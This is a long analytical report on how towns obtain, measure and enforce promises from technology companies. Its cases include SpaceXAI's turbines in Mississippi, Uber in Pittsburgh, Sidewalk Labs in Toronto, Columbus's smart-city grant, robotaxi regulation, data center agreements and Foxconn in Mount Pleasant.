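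SpaceXAI needed power sooner than the grid could deliver it, so it brought in portable gas turbines. Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. In February 2026, drone images indicated that the company was still running turbines in defiance of federal rules (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). The NAACP sued in April, and in June the federal Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security.

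The number of turbines was hard to establish. A Reuters investigation found 59 in July, all without federal clean air permits, according to The Star's *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). State regulators counted 69 that month, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, as much as one of the largest power plants in the state.

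At the end of July, SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at its Southaven facility as it brings a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant online (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), which means it would finish in the summer of 2027. It had removed 11 by August (Daily Memphian, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The permanent plant will have about a third less capacity than the temporary turbines, so the company will have to find more power unless much of the temporary capacity was spare.

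The permanent plant is also in dispute. On October 30 a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed, ruling that the plant's construction likely violated Mississippi's air regulations even though the state's regulator had allowed it (Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*). In November the regulator upheld its own permits for the plant after two days of testimony (Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*). That month the state also alleged that a company subsidiary had started building a data center in Southaven without the necessary water permits. The company is cooperating to resolve this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

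xAI signed the White House pledge in March, and its power plant is arguably what the pledge asks for. A company that generates its own electricity puts less strain on the grid, so it is less likely to raise its neighbors' bills. The proclamation contains nothing about air pollution, however. In Southaven the cost moved from the electric bill to the air and the noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone inside homes near the plant, despite a $7 million sound wall. In Memphis, Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, linked the company's first site to surges of pollution in a historically Black area. A council that hears a promise about electricity prices should ask where the replacement power will come from.

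The city's own promise is the furthest along. *City To Invest $3.2 Million Into 38109 Community* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July, Memphis said it would spend the first $3.2 million from the quarter of data center property tax that its ordinance reserves for nearby residents. If that is exactly a quarter, Colossus 1 brought the city about $13 million in tax, which anyone can check against the tax roll.

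A town hall in September ended abruptly after residents rejected the city's plan for the money and asked for spending on healthcare, according to Daily Memphian's *Southwest Memphis residents balk at city officials' $3.2 million SpaceXAI tax fund*. In November the city opened a home repair program anyway, using the first $2 million (Haslam, 2026, *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*). Low-income residents can get interest-free loans of up to $25,000 each, which the city can forgive (Hackett, 2026, *City Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair*). If every loan were for the full amount, the $2 million would pay for repairs to 80 homes.

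There is good evidence that the city set the money aside, since it has published the sum and the rules for who qualifies, and the home repair program is open. The repairs have yet to be made. The promise got this far because an ordinance, not the company, fixes the share, and because the money arrives as ordinary tax. The Memphis program does not repair the homes of families living beside the turbines in Southaven, which is across the state line in Mississippi.

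## Places used to test self-driving cars, drones and smart-city systems

Memphis can keep pressing SpaceXAI about its wastewater plant because the company can't easily move a data center. A company that tests self-driving cars or delivery drones can leave within weeks, because it works on public streets or in public airspace and most of its equipment is mobile. Officials expect jobs and better services in return for this access.

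A drone company rents a parking lot in Alder Falls for two years, hires 20 people and promises one-hour deliveries. Few people place orders, so when the lease ends the company moves its drones to another town. The data center across the road stays, and its owner pays property tax whether or not the owner's AI products sell.

A town that hosts a test has little to tax while the test runs and no leverage over the company afterward. Its benefits also depend on whether the technology works, which nobody knows at the start. The town therefore needs written promises before testing begins, which Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, didn't get.

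### Uber in Pittsburgh

Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, approached Mayor Bill Peduto with a plan he called the Pittsburgh Project, to build a center for self-driving cars in the city. In an interview carried by the Daily Herald, Peduto said Uber employed more than 200 people there by the end of that year and more than 500 by the time he spoke. In 2016 the city agreed to let Uber's self-driving cars onto its streets. *Uber is rolling out its first self-driving cars* (Hutt, 2016) reported that customers would be able to hail one by phone, with an engineer behind the wheel and an observer taking notes in the passenger seat.

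Nine months after the rides began, critics in the mayoral primary attacked Peduto for getting none of Uber's promises in writing, according to Engadget (2017). The table compares what the city expected with what had happened by then.

| What the city expected | Position in 2017 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Free rides in self-driving cars | Not delivered, according to critics; Uber had offered them only "for the time being" | Impossible to check |
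| Uber's support for a $50 million federal grant bid | Uber refused the mayor's request for money | Broken, if Uber ever promised it |
| Jobs for a neighborhood near Uber's test track | Had not appeared | Broken |
| About 1,000 jobs in the city | Uber claimed 675 | Kept in part |

The two accounts of the grant differ on whether Uber promised its support, which a signed agreement would have settled. Engadget lists that support among Uber's promises. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Self-Driving Honeymoon is Over for Uber and Pittsburgh* (2017) describes it as a request. In May 2016, Peduto asked Uber to put $25 million toward transit links around Carnegie Mellon University, and Uber said no.

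Uber had still brought 675 jobs to Pittsburgh, more than the 417 that Microsoft counted in all its Washington data centers. The company said it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the city and helped local groups such as a women's shelter, according to PYMNTS's *Pittsburgh Rethinking Uber’s Driverless Cars*. In the same article, Linda Bailey, then head of the National Association of City Transportation Officials, said the lesson for other cities was that "we need to present the city's needs upfront."

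Peduto tried to get terms from Uber afterward. He wanted the company to treat anyone who drove 40 hours a week for it as an employee with benefits, and to offer benefits to part-time drivers too. Uber would not say whether it would sign such an agreement, Government Technology reported. In July 2017 the two sides discussed electric vehicles, access for disabled riders and help for drivers who wanted to attend community college (Aupperlee, 2017, *Mayor Bill Peduto meets with Uber, relationship shows signs of improvement*), but nothing suggests that Uber ever signed an agreement.

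In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company suspended its tests nationwide. Mayor Peduto learned from social media that Uber had announced it hoped to resume testing in Pittsburgh, according to The Drive's *Pittsburgh Mayor Had No Idea*. He replied that he would allow it only under certain conditions. Uber needed the city's goodwill again, and the mayor used that leverage better than he had in 2016. The city later issued an executive order so that its transportation department could find out who was testing on its streets and how.

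### The firms that stayed

In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another company that TribLive had listed as testing around Pittsburgh. Testing continued in Pennsylvania without Uber. In 2021 eight companies were testing there, with about 30 automated vehicles on the state's roads on any given day, according to the state's transportation department (PennDOT, 2021).

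In *PennDOT Act 130 Reporting* (2025), Herrmann, Tobias and colleagues held focus groups with 35 experts on what self-driving vehicles had done for Pennsylvania. One participant cited a conservative estimate that the Pittsburgh region's automated systems industry had 71 companies and more than 6,300 employees.

The estimate covers more than cars, and public testing probably caused only part of the growth. Carnegie Mellon was researching self-driving vehicles long before Uber arrived, and the university's engineers were a large part of why companies came. Participants also complained that many young people who earn robotics degrees in Pennsylvania leave to work elsewhere. Unlike most test towns, Pittsburgh had the laboratory as well as the cars. A town that hosts only vehicles gets jobs for safety drivers and mechanics, which a company can move as easily as it moves the vehicles.

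### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

In October 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition to plan Quayside, a site on Toronto's waterfront, for Waterfront Toronto, the public agency redeveloping the area. In June 2019 it published a 1,500-page plan that included heated sidewalks, timber towers, "raincoats" for buildings, and sensors throughout the neighborhood. The project never reached the testing stage.

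On-Site's *Sidewalk Labs pulls out of smart city project planned for Toronto waterfront* reports that the company forecast 44,000 jobs, C$4.3 billion a year in tax revenue and C$14.2 billion a year in added economic output. The company's Toronto office employed 30 people at the time.

The forecast of 44,000 jobs was for a much larger area than Quayside. Waterfront Toronto voted in 2019 to cut the plan from 190 acres to 12, TTJ reported, and the forecast for those 12 acres was about 3,900 jobs. The smaller plan still promised 2,500 homes, 1,000 of them to rent below the market rate.

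Sidewalk Labs and the agency never reached a final deal. A board member resigned over concerns about the partnership, and two of the agency's digital advisers also left. The remaining advisers called the plan "frustratingly abstract", according to The Logic, and set conditions for continuing, including that the company follow Canada's existing and future privacy laws when it collected data. The board was due to decide on March 31, 2020, according to Dezeen's *Sidewalk Labs abandons Toronto smart city during pandemic*, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule, and the company withdrew in May.

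Sidewalk Labs' chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" for the end of its Toronto project. The journalist Robert Hackett doubted this, titling his 2020 article *Sidewalk Labs’ Toronto project was dead on arrival*. The two explanations could both be true. The company had hoped to spread its costs over 190 acres, so it had a weak case for building on 12, and a falling property market would have weakened that case further.

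Sidewalk Labs broke no agreement by leaving, because Waterfront Toronto had never accepted its plan. The agency spent two and a half years on a proposal that was never carried out, but it hadn't approved a building or given the company final rights over the site. Its slow, conditional process protected it better than Pittsburgh's quick welcome protected that city.

### Columbus, Ohio: services that few people used

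Columbus won the Smart City Challenge, the federal competition for which Peduto had wanted Uber's money. The city received $40 million from the US Department of Transportation and $10 million from the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation, and local and state governments added $19 million, according to WOSU (2021). Because public money paid for the program, the city published a final report in 2021, and outsiders can check what happened far more easily than in Pittsburgh.

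| Planned service | Use |
|---|---|
| Six kiosks for planning trips | Eight trips planned between July 2020 and March 2021 |
| Pivot, an app for planning and reserving trips | About 1,100 downloads |
| Self-driving shuttle downtown | More than 15,000 rides in ten months |
| Self-driving shuttle in the Linden neighborhood | Carried passengers for 15 days, then nearly 130,000 meals |
| Convoys of partly automated trucks | Canceled |
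| Rides to prenatal appointments | 143 participants; median trips rose from two to 19 |

Planetizen's *Five Years Later, 'Smart Cities Challenge' Promise Unfulfilled* (2021) is the source of the low figures. It describes the Linden shuttle as averaging 4 miles per hour until a sudden stop sent a rider to the hospital. The better figures come from Columbus's own program, Smart Columbus. Both sets are probably accurate. The pandemic began just as several services opened, so nobody knows how many people would have used them in a normal year.

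Columbus delivered most of what it had planned, and judged on delivery alone, its promises would rate "kept in part" or better. But residents had hoped for an easier way to get around. The program reports that travelers starting from Linden's transit center can now reach at least 20,000 more jobs within 30 minutes than earlier trip-planning tools allowed. That figure describes trips people could take. Few can have used the new tool to plan one, since it had 1,100 downloads in a city of about 900,000.

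The prenatal rides worked best. Organizers assigned women at random to the improved service or the usual one, so the gain is unlikely to be due to who signed up. But the service ended after its 20-month trial, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022), and nobody had promised to pay for a permanent one. The trial cost about $1.28 million to set up and run, or roughly $9,000 per participant, not counting the full cost of the rides. More than half of that went to consultants and the study's leaders, so a permanent service could cost much less per person.

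The program also claims that the grant "generated or induced" 2,366 jobs, a figure from Ohio State University. Like the advance estimates for data centers, this figure isn't a count of people hired. Some equipment remained in use after the grant, including devices that let vehicles communicate with traffic signals.

### Amazon's drones in California and Texas

Amazon chose Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, for its first drone deliveries in 2022. In its announcement, Amazon promised both towns new jobs and partnerships with local organizations, but in terms too general to check. The head of the Texas A&M University System welcomed the company, saying the work in College Station would advance drone delivery for the rest of the country. He was right that a successful test would help other towns that get the service later, but the host town has to live with the noise from testing.

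Amazon began drone deliveries in Lockeford, California, in December 2022. In April 2024 it announced that they would end, on the same day it announced a new site in Arizona, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon ends California drone delivery, shifts focus to Arizona* (2024). It offered staff jobs at other sites, which was decent treatment for the workers but left the town with none of the jobs. Amazon had aimed for 10,000 drone deliveries by the end of 2023, and low demand may have contributed to the closure, according to McLaughlin's *Amazon Pulls Out of Drone Delivery in California* (2024).

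College Station residents complained about the noise of Amazon's delivery drones, comparing them to chain saws, leaf blowers and a "giant hive of bees", according to FLYING's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether commercial drones may fly, still approved changes to Amazon's operations in September 2024, after finding that the changes would have no significant environmental impact.

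Residents got further by dealing with Amazon directly. After meeting homeowners, the company agreed to fly less often and look for another base, and it chose not to renew its lease. It also switched to a newer drone, which seems to have addressed the noise complaints. Amazon made its last deliveries in the city on August 31, 2025 (Magill, 2025, *Amazon Shifts Drone Delivery Strategy to New U.S. Cities*). In its letter to customers, Amazon cited the expiring lease and its plans elsewhere, and did not mention noise in the quoted passage.

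No one appears to have promised either town how long the drone service would last. College Station had it for less than three years and Lockeford for less than two. The service was easy to end, which benefited neighbors who disliked the drones, whereas a data center is unlikely to be moved because of its noise.

### Who can set terms in 2026

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in many American cities. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Twenty-six states allowed full deployment of automated vehicles as of April 2026, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026). In 2017 the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) advised cities to state their needs early. Its 2026 guide, *Getting Started*, advises them to find out first whether the law lets them set any terms.

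| Who decides | Where | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| The state, which bars local rules | Florida, Texas, Pennsylvania | Ask companies to cooperate |
| The state, through its own permits | California | Receive notice of tests and lobby the state |
| Still unsettled | Washington State, Illinois, Minnesota | Draft rules that the state might override |
| The city's own council | Washington, D.C. | Set permits, limits and taxes |

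Pittsburgh no longer has the regulatory power it failed to use in 2016. A 2022 state law, Act 130, made PennDOT the only regulator of highly automated vehicles and barred municipalities from making their own rules, according to PennDOT's *Pennsylvania*. Supporters have a reasonable case for the law, since participants in the focus groups said some companies had considered moving their work to states with friendlier laws and that Act 130 gave them a reason to stay.

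Under Pennsylvania's testing guidance, companies file a form twice a year reporting roughly how many people they employ on testing in the state, how many new jobs resulted and how many facilities they opened. Pittsburgh never got this information from Uber. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia, notes that PennDOT will share the form with any municipality where testing takes place. That lets a city check a company's jobs claims, though it can't require any jobs.

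Companies must notify local authorities before testing driverless cars in California, but they do not need local permission. In September 2026 the San Diego city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transportation officials repeated the request in November, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

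After the state legislature failed to agree on a law, the Minneapolis council passed its own ordinance. It would have required a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every robotaxi from October 2027. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare drivers. A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey called the measure "a back door ban" and said it would tempt the state to take away the city's power, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). It was unclear whether the city had that power. Frey vetoed the ordinance, and in October the council voted 7 to 5 to override him, two votes short of the nine needed.

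The mayor's worry was realistic. Missouri's House voted 96 to 48 for a bill that would have barred cities from prohibiting robotaxis or imposing taxes and fees on them, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. The bill did not become law. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would override state and local bans on self-driving passenger cars, although it seemed unlikely to pass this session.

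Washington, D.C., where cars still need a driver, has come closest to putting terms in writing. A bill before its council would create permits, cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). At 40,000 miles a year, one car would owe $6,000 and a thousand cars would owe $6 million. The money would go to the transit agency and a fund for workers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The council would not have to rely on a company's forecast of local benefits, because the tax would rise with the miles driven. Robotaxi companies broadly supported the bill at a July hearing but objected to the cap and the tax. The local Teamsters union opposed it because it would cost drivers their jobs.

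Even a city with full legal power has to consider that operators can easily go elsewhere. Operators told Buckley and colleagues that they would give low priority to any market whose rules cost too much, and that they choose their first neighborhoods to maximize revenue. Washington, D.C. can probably ask for more than most places, because companies want to show their cars to Congress.

Cities have more influence over a company that needs something from them besides use of the roads. Operators of self-driving shuttles usually work under contract to a transit agency or another public body, which can set routes and service levels in the contract. Detroit's benefits ordinance applied to Ford at Michigan Central because Ford had a building project there, and a company that only drove its cars through the city would owe nothing under it.

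Robotaxi fleets also need depots with a lot of land and enough electricity to charge the cars. City officials told Buckley and colleagues they feared that companies would put these depots in poor neighborhoods, which would get the traffic but not the service. Some operators were open to a deal in which a city helps them find a site near an area with little transit, so that cars reach its residents sooner. Where state law leaves land use to cities, a city could write that deal into the depot's permit.

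## How communities check and enforce promises

A clause in a depot permit or a tax agreement helps a town only if somebody can enforce it. Five conditions have to hold:

1. Residents or officials know the exact terms.
2. Somebody measures what the company delivers.
3. A person or public body that cares about the result has the legal right to act.
4. Breaking the promise costs the company more than keeping it.
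5. Whoever holds the right to act is willing to use it.

These conditions form a chain, because a company can fall short at little cost if any one of them fails.

The Alder Falls agreement requires the data center to employ 40 people and fines the company for any shortfall. The contract is public and the fine is large, but the company counts its own staff and the town has no right to see the payroll. The center employs 30 people for six years, and the town never bills the company for the shortfall.

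### Learning the terms

Officials often sign secrecy agreements before negotiating, as one did in Effingham County, so residents can't comment while the terms can still change. A signed contract is easier to get through a records request, as the Federation of American Scientists showed, but the requester has to know it exists.

Some contracts limit what the public can see after they are signed. In DeKalb, Illinois, the developer can redact records before the city releases them, and it pays for the city's defense if the requester sues, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The city therefore has little financial reason to release the redacted information. In El Paso, Texas, when the city asks the developer for documents to answer a records request, the developer can mark them as confidential.

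Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as floor plans. Keeping job counts secret is harder to justify. Water and power figures fall in between, because a competitor might use them to estimate how much computing a site does.

In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court ruled in *Boeing Co. v. Paxton* that governments could withhold records if releasing them would put the government or a business at a competitive disadvantage. The Texas Observer reported that officials used the ruling to hide details of a $265 million power plant deal in Denton. The Hays Free Press reported that by the end of 2019 the attorney general had issued more than 4,000 rulings that let governments and companies withhold contract details, sometimes including the final price. A law that took effect in January 2020 made the prices and promises in government contracts public again.

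State tax exemptions are often harder to trace than local contracts. Of the 36 states that subsidize data centers, only 11 publish the names of the companies that benefit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the other 25, residents may be unable to find out whether a nearby data center is required to create jobs in return for state subsidies.

### Measuring what companies deliver

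Nevada audits the data centers that receive its tax breaks, but it lets companies that pass their audits decide whether the public can read the results. The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans get few details into data centers receiving tax breaks* bases this on a tax break agreement that its reporters obtained. State law, however, makes an audit public once it is complete and any appeals are over, and a company can ask for secrecy only to protect trade secrets or other proprietary information.

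In February the reporters requested every completed data center audit. The Governor's Office of Economic Development refused, saying it could release audits only of companies that had failed to comply. Under that policy, nobody outside the government can check a finding that a company kept its promises. The office's director, Tom Burns, said the office follows state law and its lawyer's advice. Patrick File, a media law professor at the University of Nevada, Reno, said the only way to challenge such a refusal is to sue.

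The office does publish a summary every two years, with each company's jobs, wages and investment, which is more than many states disclose. The summaries have serious gaps:

- The latest one has audit results only for tax breaks approved in 2015 and 2016.
- It combines the results for Switch, a large data center company, with those for Switch's other tax breaks, so readers can't tell how many jobs the data centers created.
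- For a decade the summaries said that audits took place after two years, but the agreement schedules them after five and ten.

The last error makes one case impossible to interpret. A January 2021 summary listed a data center approved in May 2016 as audited, with no jobs created. If that was the five-year audit, the company should have failed. If it was an earlier audit, the office's claim that it never changed the schedule is wrong. Nevada could audit data centers more often, since it audited the carmaker Tesla every quarter at first and now audits it every year.

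The tax breaks reduced local governments' sales and use tax revenue by $537 million from fiscal 2017 to 2025, according to The Nevada Independent, already more than the $457 million the state projected for all its data center deals. The office does not track whether the centers produced the tax revenue and economic activity it projected in return.

A town can require better measurement in its own contract. St. Louis requires yearly reports on electricity, water and waste heat, and a yearly noise test by an outside firm. El Paso can inspect its site once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. Festus, Missouri, gets no regular reports. Washington State collects data but keeps each company's deadlines confidential, so outsiders cannot use the data.

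Measurement can also fail because the law counts the wrong thing. In 2015 Michigan exempted data centers from sales and use tax after Switch said its project near Grand Rapids would bring 1,000 jobs. Under the law, the tax breaks would end automatically unless data centers across the state together created 400 jobs by 2022 and 1,000 by 2026 (Michigan Public, 2015).

Bridge Michigan reported that Switch had created 26 jobs by the 2022 deadline. Switch replied in Bridge Michigan that the figure was unfair because it dated from the pandemic, and said it had created 78 full-time positions and more than 800 jobs in the data center industry by the end of 2022. If both figures are right, the industry gained twice the required number of jobs, but Switch itself created less than a tenth of the jobs it promised. Legislators later extended the exemption to 2050, and in some cases to 2066, according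 to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Legislature extends tax breaks for data center*.

### Who has the right to act

American courts generally let only the parties enforce a contract, unless the contract clearly gives someone else that right. In most data center agreements, the parties are a local government and a developer. A resident of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, who thinks a data center is too loud can complain to the city but can't sue under the benefits agreement unless a court finds that it gives residents that right. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Lancaster's agreement has no community body to oversee compliance, and recommends that future agreements create a community board that can go to court itself.

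In 2016 Facebook signed an agreement with a coalition of community groups over the expansion of its offices in Menlo Park, California, and committed almost $20 million to affordable housing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such agreements make the groups parties to a contract, but to enforce it they also need money for lawyers and, as the Brooklyn arena agreement showed, independence from the developer. Groups without a contract can sometimes sue under environmental law, as the NAACP is doing over SpaceXAI's gas turbines in Mississippi.

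Even a local government may have to wait before it can sue. In Frederick County, Maryland, a developer has 60 days to fix a breach, and the two sides must then go through non-binding arbitration before either can go to court. In Festus, the developer has 30 days, and then the two sides must meet and go through non-binding mediation. These steps are reasonable for a dispute about a late report, since a lawsuit would cost both sides far more, but they are poorly suited to a dispute about a loud cooling system, because the noise continues in the meantime.

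The Frederick agreement protects the developer more quickly. If the county changes its zoning or regulations in a way that reduces what the developer can build, that automatically counts as a breach, and the developer's deadlines are suspended until the county reverses the change.

Pima County, Arizona, gave up most of its legal options. It cannot ask a court to order the developer to do what the contract promises (specific performance). It also cannot claim losses that follow from a breach (consequential damages), such as the cost of a road it built because it expected the project. If the developer stops matching its electricity use with renewable energy credits, the county can only ask for talks and then non-binding mediation.

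### What a breach costs the company

A remedy changes a company's behavior only if it costs more than the promise.

Each employee at the Alder Falls data center costs the company $100,000 a year, so leaving ten required jobs unfilled saves it $1 million. If the contract fines the company $20,000 for each missing job, it pays $200,000 and still saves $800,000. If the town instead cuts its $5 million yearly tax rebate by a quarter, because a quarter of the jobs are missing, the company loses $1.25 million and would do better to hire.

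It also matters who holds the money when the company falls short. A town that pays rebates can simply pay less, but a town that has already given its benefit must collect from a company that may dispute the bill. The Federation of American Scientists describes these remedies:

| Place | What triggers the remedy | What the local government can do | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | The owners miss a payment | Draw on a letter of credit | A bank |
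| El Paso, Texas | The site has fewer than 50 full-time employees | Pay smaller rebates | The city |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | The developer defaults and doesn't fix it in 60 days | Suspend or end the deal and recover legal fees | The city, for rebates not yet paid |
| Warrenton, Missouri | A phase has fewer than 35 new jobs after five years, or average pay is below $100,000 | Charge extra payments in lieu of taxes | The company |
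| St. Louis, Missouri | The developer hires too few people or tax revenue falls short | Collect fixed damages | The company |
| Marysville, Ohio | The data center stops operating for over a year | Recover up to three years of taxes | The company, but the city has a lien |
| Pima County, Arizona | The developer breaks its renewable energy promise | Ask for talks and mediation | Nobody |

Lancaster's letter of credit is the easiest of these remedies to use, because the city can collect from the bank without first winning a lawsuit. The city can instead accept a corporate guarantee, which would be weaker because the city might have to sue the guarantor. But the guarantor must have a net worth of at least $100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

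El Paso's incentives are large enough to influence the developer. They come to about $7.3 million a year for the first phase, while 50 employees at $100,000 each would cost $5 million. But a company that needs about 50 people to run the site anyway will easily keep its hiring promise, so the clause may never affect how many people it hires.

Because its damages are fixed, St. Louis does not have to prove how much it lost, but the damages cover only 15% of a tax shortfall. Marysville's remedy applies only to closure, and nobody seems to have tested a clause like it. Several people who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data center that had ever shut down or gone through formal decommissioning.

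State laws can be much harsher. Virginia requires most data centers that use its sales tax exemption to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, generally within three years. A company that misses either target, even by one job, must repay all the tax it saved, plus interest, according to the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that signs the exemption agreements.

Such a rule should deter companies, but when one narrowly misses its target, officials must either demand a sum far larger than the harm or find a reason not to. A penalty that grows with the shortfall, as in El Paso, is easier to apply. Virginia does at least recover money from companies that fall short on its ordinary grants.

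### When the site changes hands

The company that signs an agreement may not own the data center for long. Developers sell finished sites to technology companies, lease them to tenants and borrow against them, and a bank may take over if a borrower defaults. The agreement's transfer clause determines whether the town can still hold anyone to the promise.

Frederick County has the strongest protection of the ten places the Federation of American Scientists compared. Any transfer needs the county's approval, which it can't unreasonably refuse. The obligations "run with the land", so they bind whoever owns it, and lenders' claims must rank behind the county's. In Lancaster, an owner must pass its obligations to the buyer before transferring the property.

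Other agreements are looser:

- Cedar Rapids must consent to a sale, and the buyer must accept all the obligations in writing. The city has no such say when the developer leases out part of the project or transfers it to an affiliate.
- El Paso's developer can transfer its obligations to an affiliate or a future owner simply by notifying the city.
- Marysville's developer can transfer the agreement to an affiliate or a buyer without the city's approval, and it is released from liability once it gives notice.

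Marysville's clause matters because an affiliate can be a shell company with almost no assets. If a wealthy developer transferred the agreement to one, the city would have no one to sue who could pay a judgment. The city's lien on the property would help only if the data center had closed, because closure is the only event the lien covers.

Developers need some freedom to transfer a site, because a bank will hesitate to lend billions of dollars against a building that it can't sell without a council vote. Frederick's arrangement seems a fair compromise, since a developer can transfer the building but the promises still bind the new owner. In Cedar Rapids, if a lender forecloses and the new owner doesn't join the agreement, the city can treat that as a default.

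### Foxconn in Mount Pleasant

Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of about 27,000 people, has been through nearly every stage of enforcing promises. Microsoft now operates a data center there on land that local governments prepared for Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

In 2017 Wisconsin Governor Scott Walker's administration offered Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits over 15 years to build an LCD screen factory. In return, Foxconn would invest $10 billion and create 13,000 full-time jobs, according to *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?* (Cushman, 2021). Local incentives and public works brought the potential subsidy to about $4 billion. Foxconn never built the factory as planned, and at the end of 2019 it had fewer than 300 full-time workers in the state.

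Wisconsin's economic development agency refused to pay any credits under that contract because Foxconn had hired too few people. The agency didn't have to recover money or go to court, since the credits were due only after the company had hired. Tony Evers, a critic of the deal, defeated Walker in the 2018 election, and in April 2021 his administration agreed to a new contract with Foxconn. WUWM (2021) reported that the new contract reduced the potential incentives by $2.77 billion.

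| Term | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
| Maximum credits per job | $219,000 | $55,000 |

Foxconn did better against the smaller targets. By the end of 2024 it had invested more than $700 million and created more than 1,200 jobs, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026). That is about 83% of the new job target, and the contract pays credits once the company reaches 80% of a year's target. The promise of 13,000 jobs therefore rates as "rewritten", though Foxconn had not quite met the new target. Under a November 2025 amendment, Foxconn can earn another $16 million if it invests $569 million more and creates 1,374 more jobs, according to *WEDC, Foxconn announce additional $569 million investment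 in Racine County* (Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, 2025).

The village and Racine County were in a much weaker position than the state, because they had spent money before Foxconn hired anyone. They borrowed to buy land and build infrastructure, and at the end of 2018 they owed $350 million, according to the *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial advisers. They planned to repay the debt with the extra property tax from new buildings in the district. The state backs 40% of the debt with a "moral obligation" pledge, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *TID 5 QA March 2022 Update* (2022), but such a pledge doesn't legally bind legislators to pay.

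A guarantee from Foxconn protected the local governments. Foxconn had promised to add at least $1.4 billion in taxable property, and if it built less, it would still pay tax on the full amount. For the 2026 payment the calculation is:

1. The buildings in Foxconn's part of the district had added $410 million in value by January 2025.
2. That leaves a shortfall of $990 million.
3. At a tax rate of $15.62 per $1,000, Foxconn owes a make-up payment of about $15.5 million on top of its ordinary property tax.

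Foxconn paid $14.3 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025. A village spokesman told Conquest-Ware that these payments showed the company was meeting its financial commitments. He is right about this promise, which the village enforced with no dispute mentioned in its own reports. Foxconn also lost a $100 million grant from the village because it had not met the job requirements of the original state contract.

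However, the guarantee costs Foxconn less than it appears to. Ehlers expects the make-up payments to stop after 2026, because they end once property in three parts of the district has gained $2 billion in value, regardless of who owns it. Microsoft's buildings will account for most of that gain. Foxconn's area would then be worth about $505 million, roughly 36% of what the company guaranteed.

The projections also show the village repaying all $44.8 million of the make-up payments without interest between 2036 and 2038, presumably to Foxconn. On that schedule, the payments work like a loan from Foxconn. They still helped the village, because they arrived when it had debts to pay and little tax revenue to cover them.

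Microsoft provided much of the rescue. In 2023 it agreed to buy 315 acres for $50 million (Richmond 2023), and later agreements added about 1,000 acres. According to Racine County, Foxconn gave up its rights to the first parcel and received the sale price, less costs, toward repayment of its $60 million advance. Ehlers shows that Foxconn got back the full $60 million in 2023. Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Deal With Microsoft Has No Public Subsidies* reported that Microsoft guaranteed $1.4 billion in property value by 2028, in addition to Foxconn's guarantee.

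This is what each government had paid, avoided or still owed:

| Government | Cost | Recovered or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| State of Wisconsin | Roughly $44 million in credits paid since 2020, by PBS Wisconsin's count when Microsoft bought more land | Up to $2.77 billion in credits it no longer had to offer |
| Village and county | About $219 million still owed at the end of 2025 | $29.3 million in make-up payments, land sales to Microsoft and the $100 million grant |

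Ehlers projects that the village and county will pay off the debt in 2033. They would have been in serious trouble if Foxconn had stopped paying before Microsoft arrived. The village said it would have taken Foxconn's land and other assets, which assessors valued at more than $520 million, but a half-used factory complex might have sold for much less. The state had useful leverage because its 2021 contract stays in force only if Foxconn keeps its agreements with the local governments, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A default in Mount Pleasant would therefore also have cost the company its state credits.

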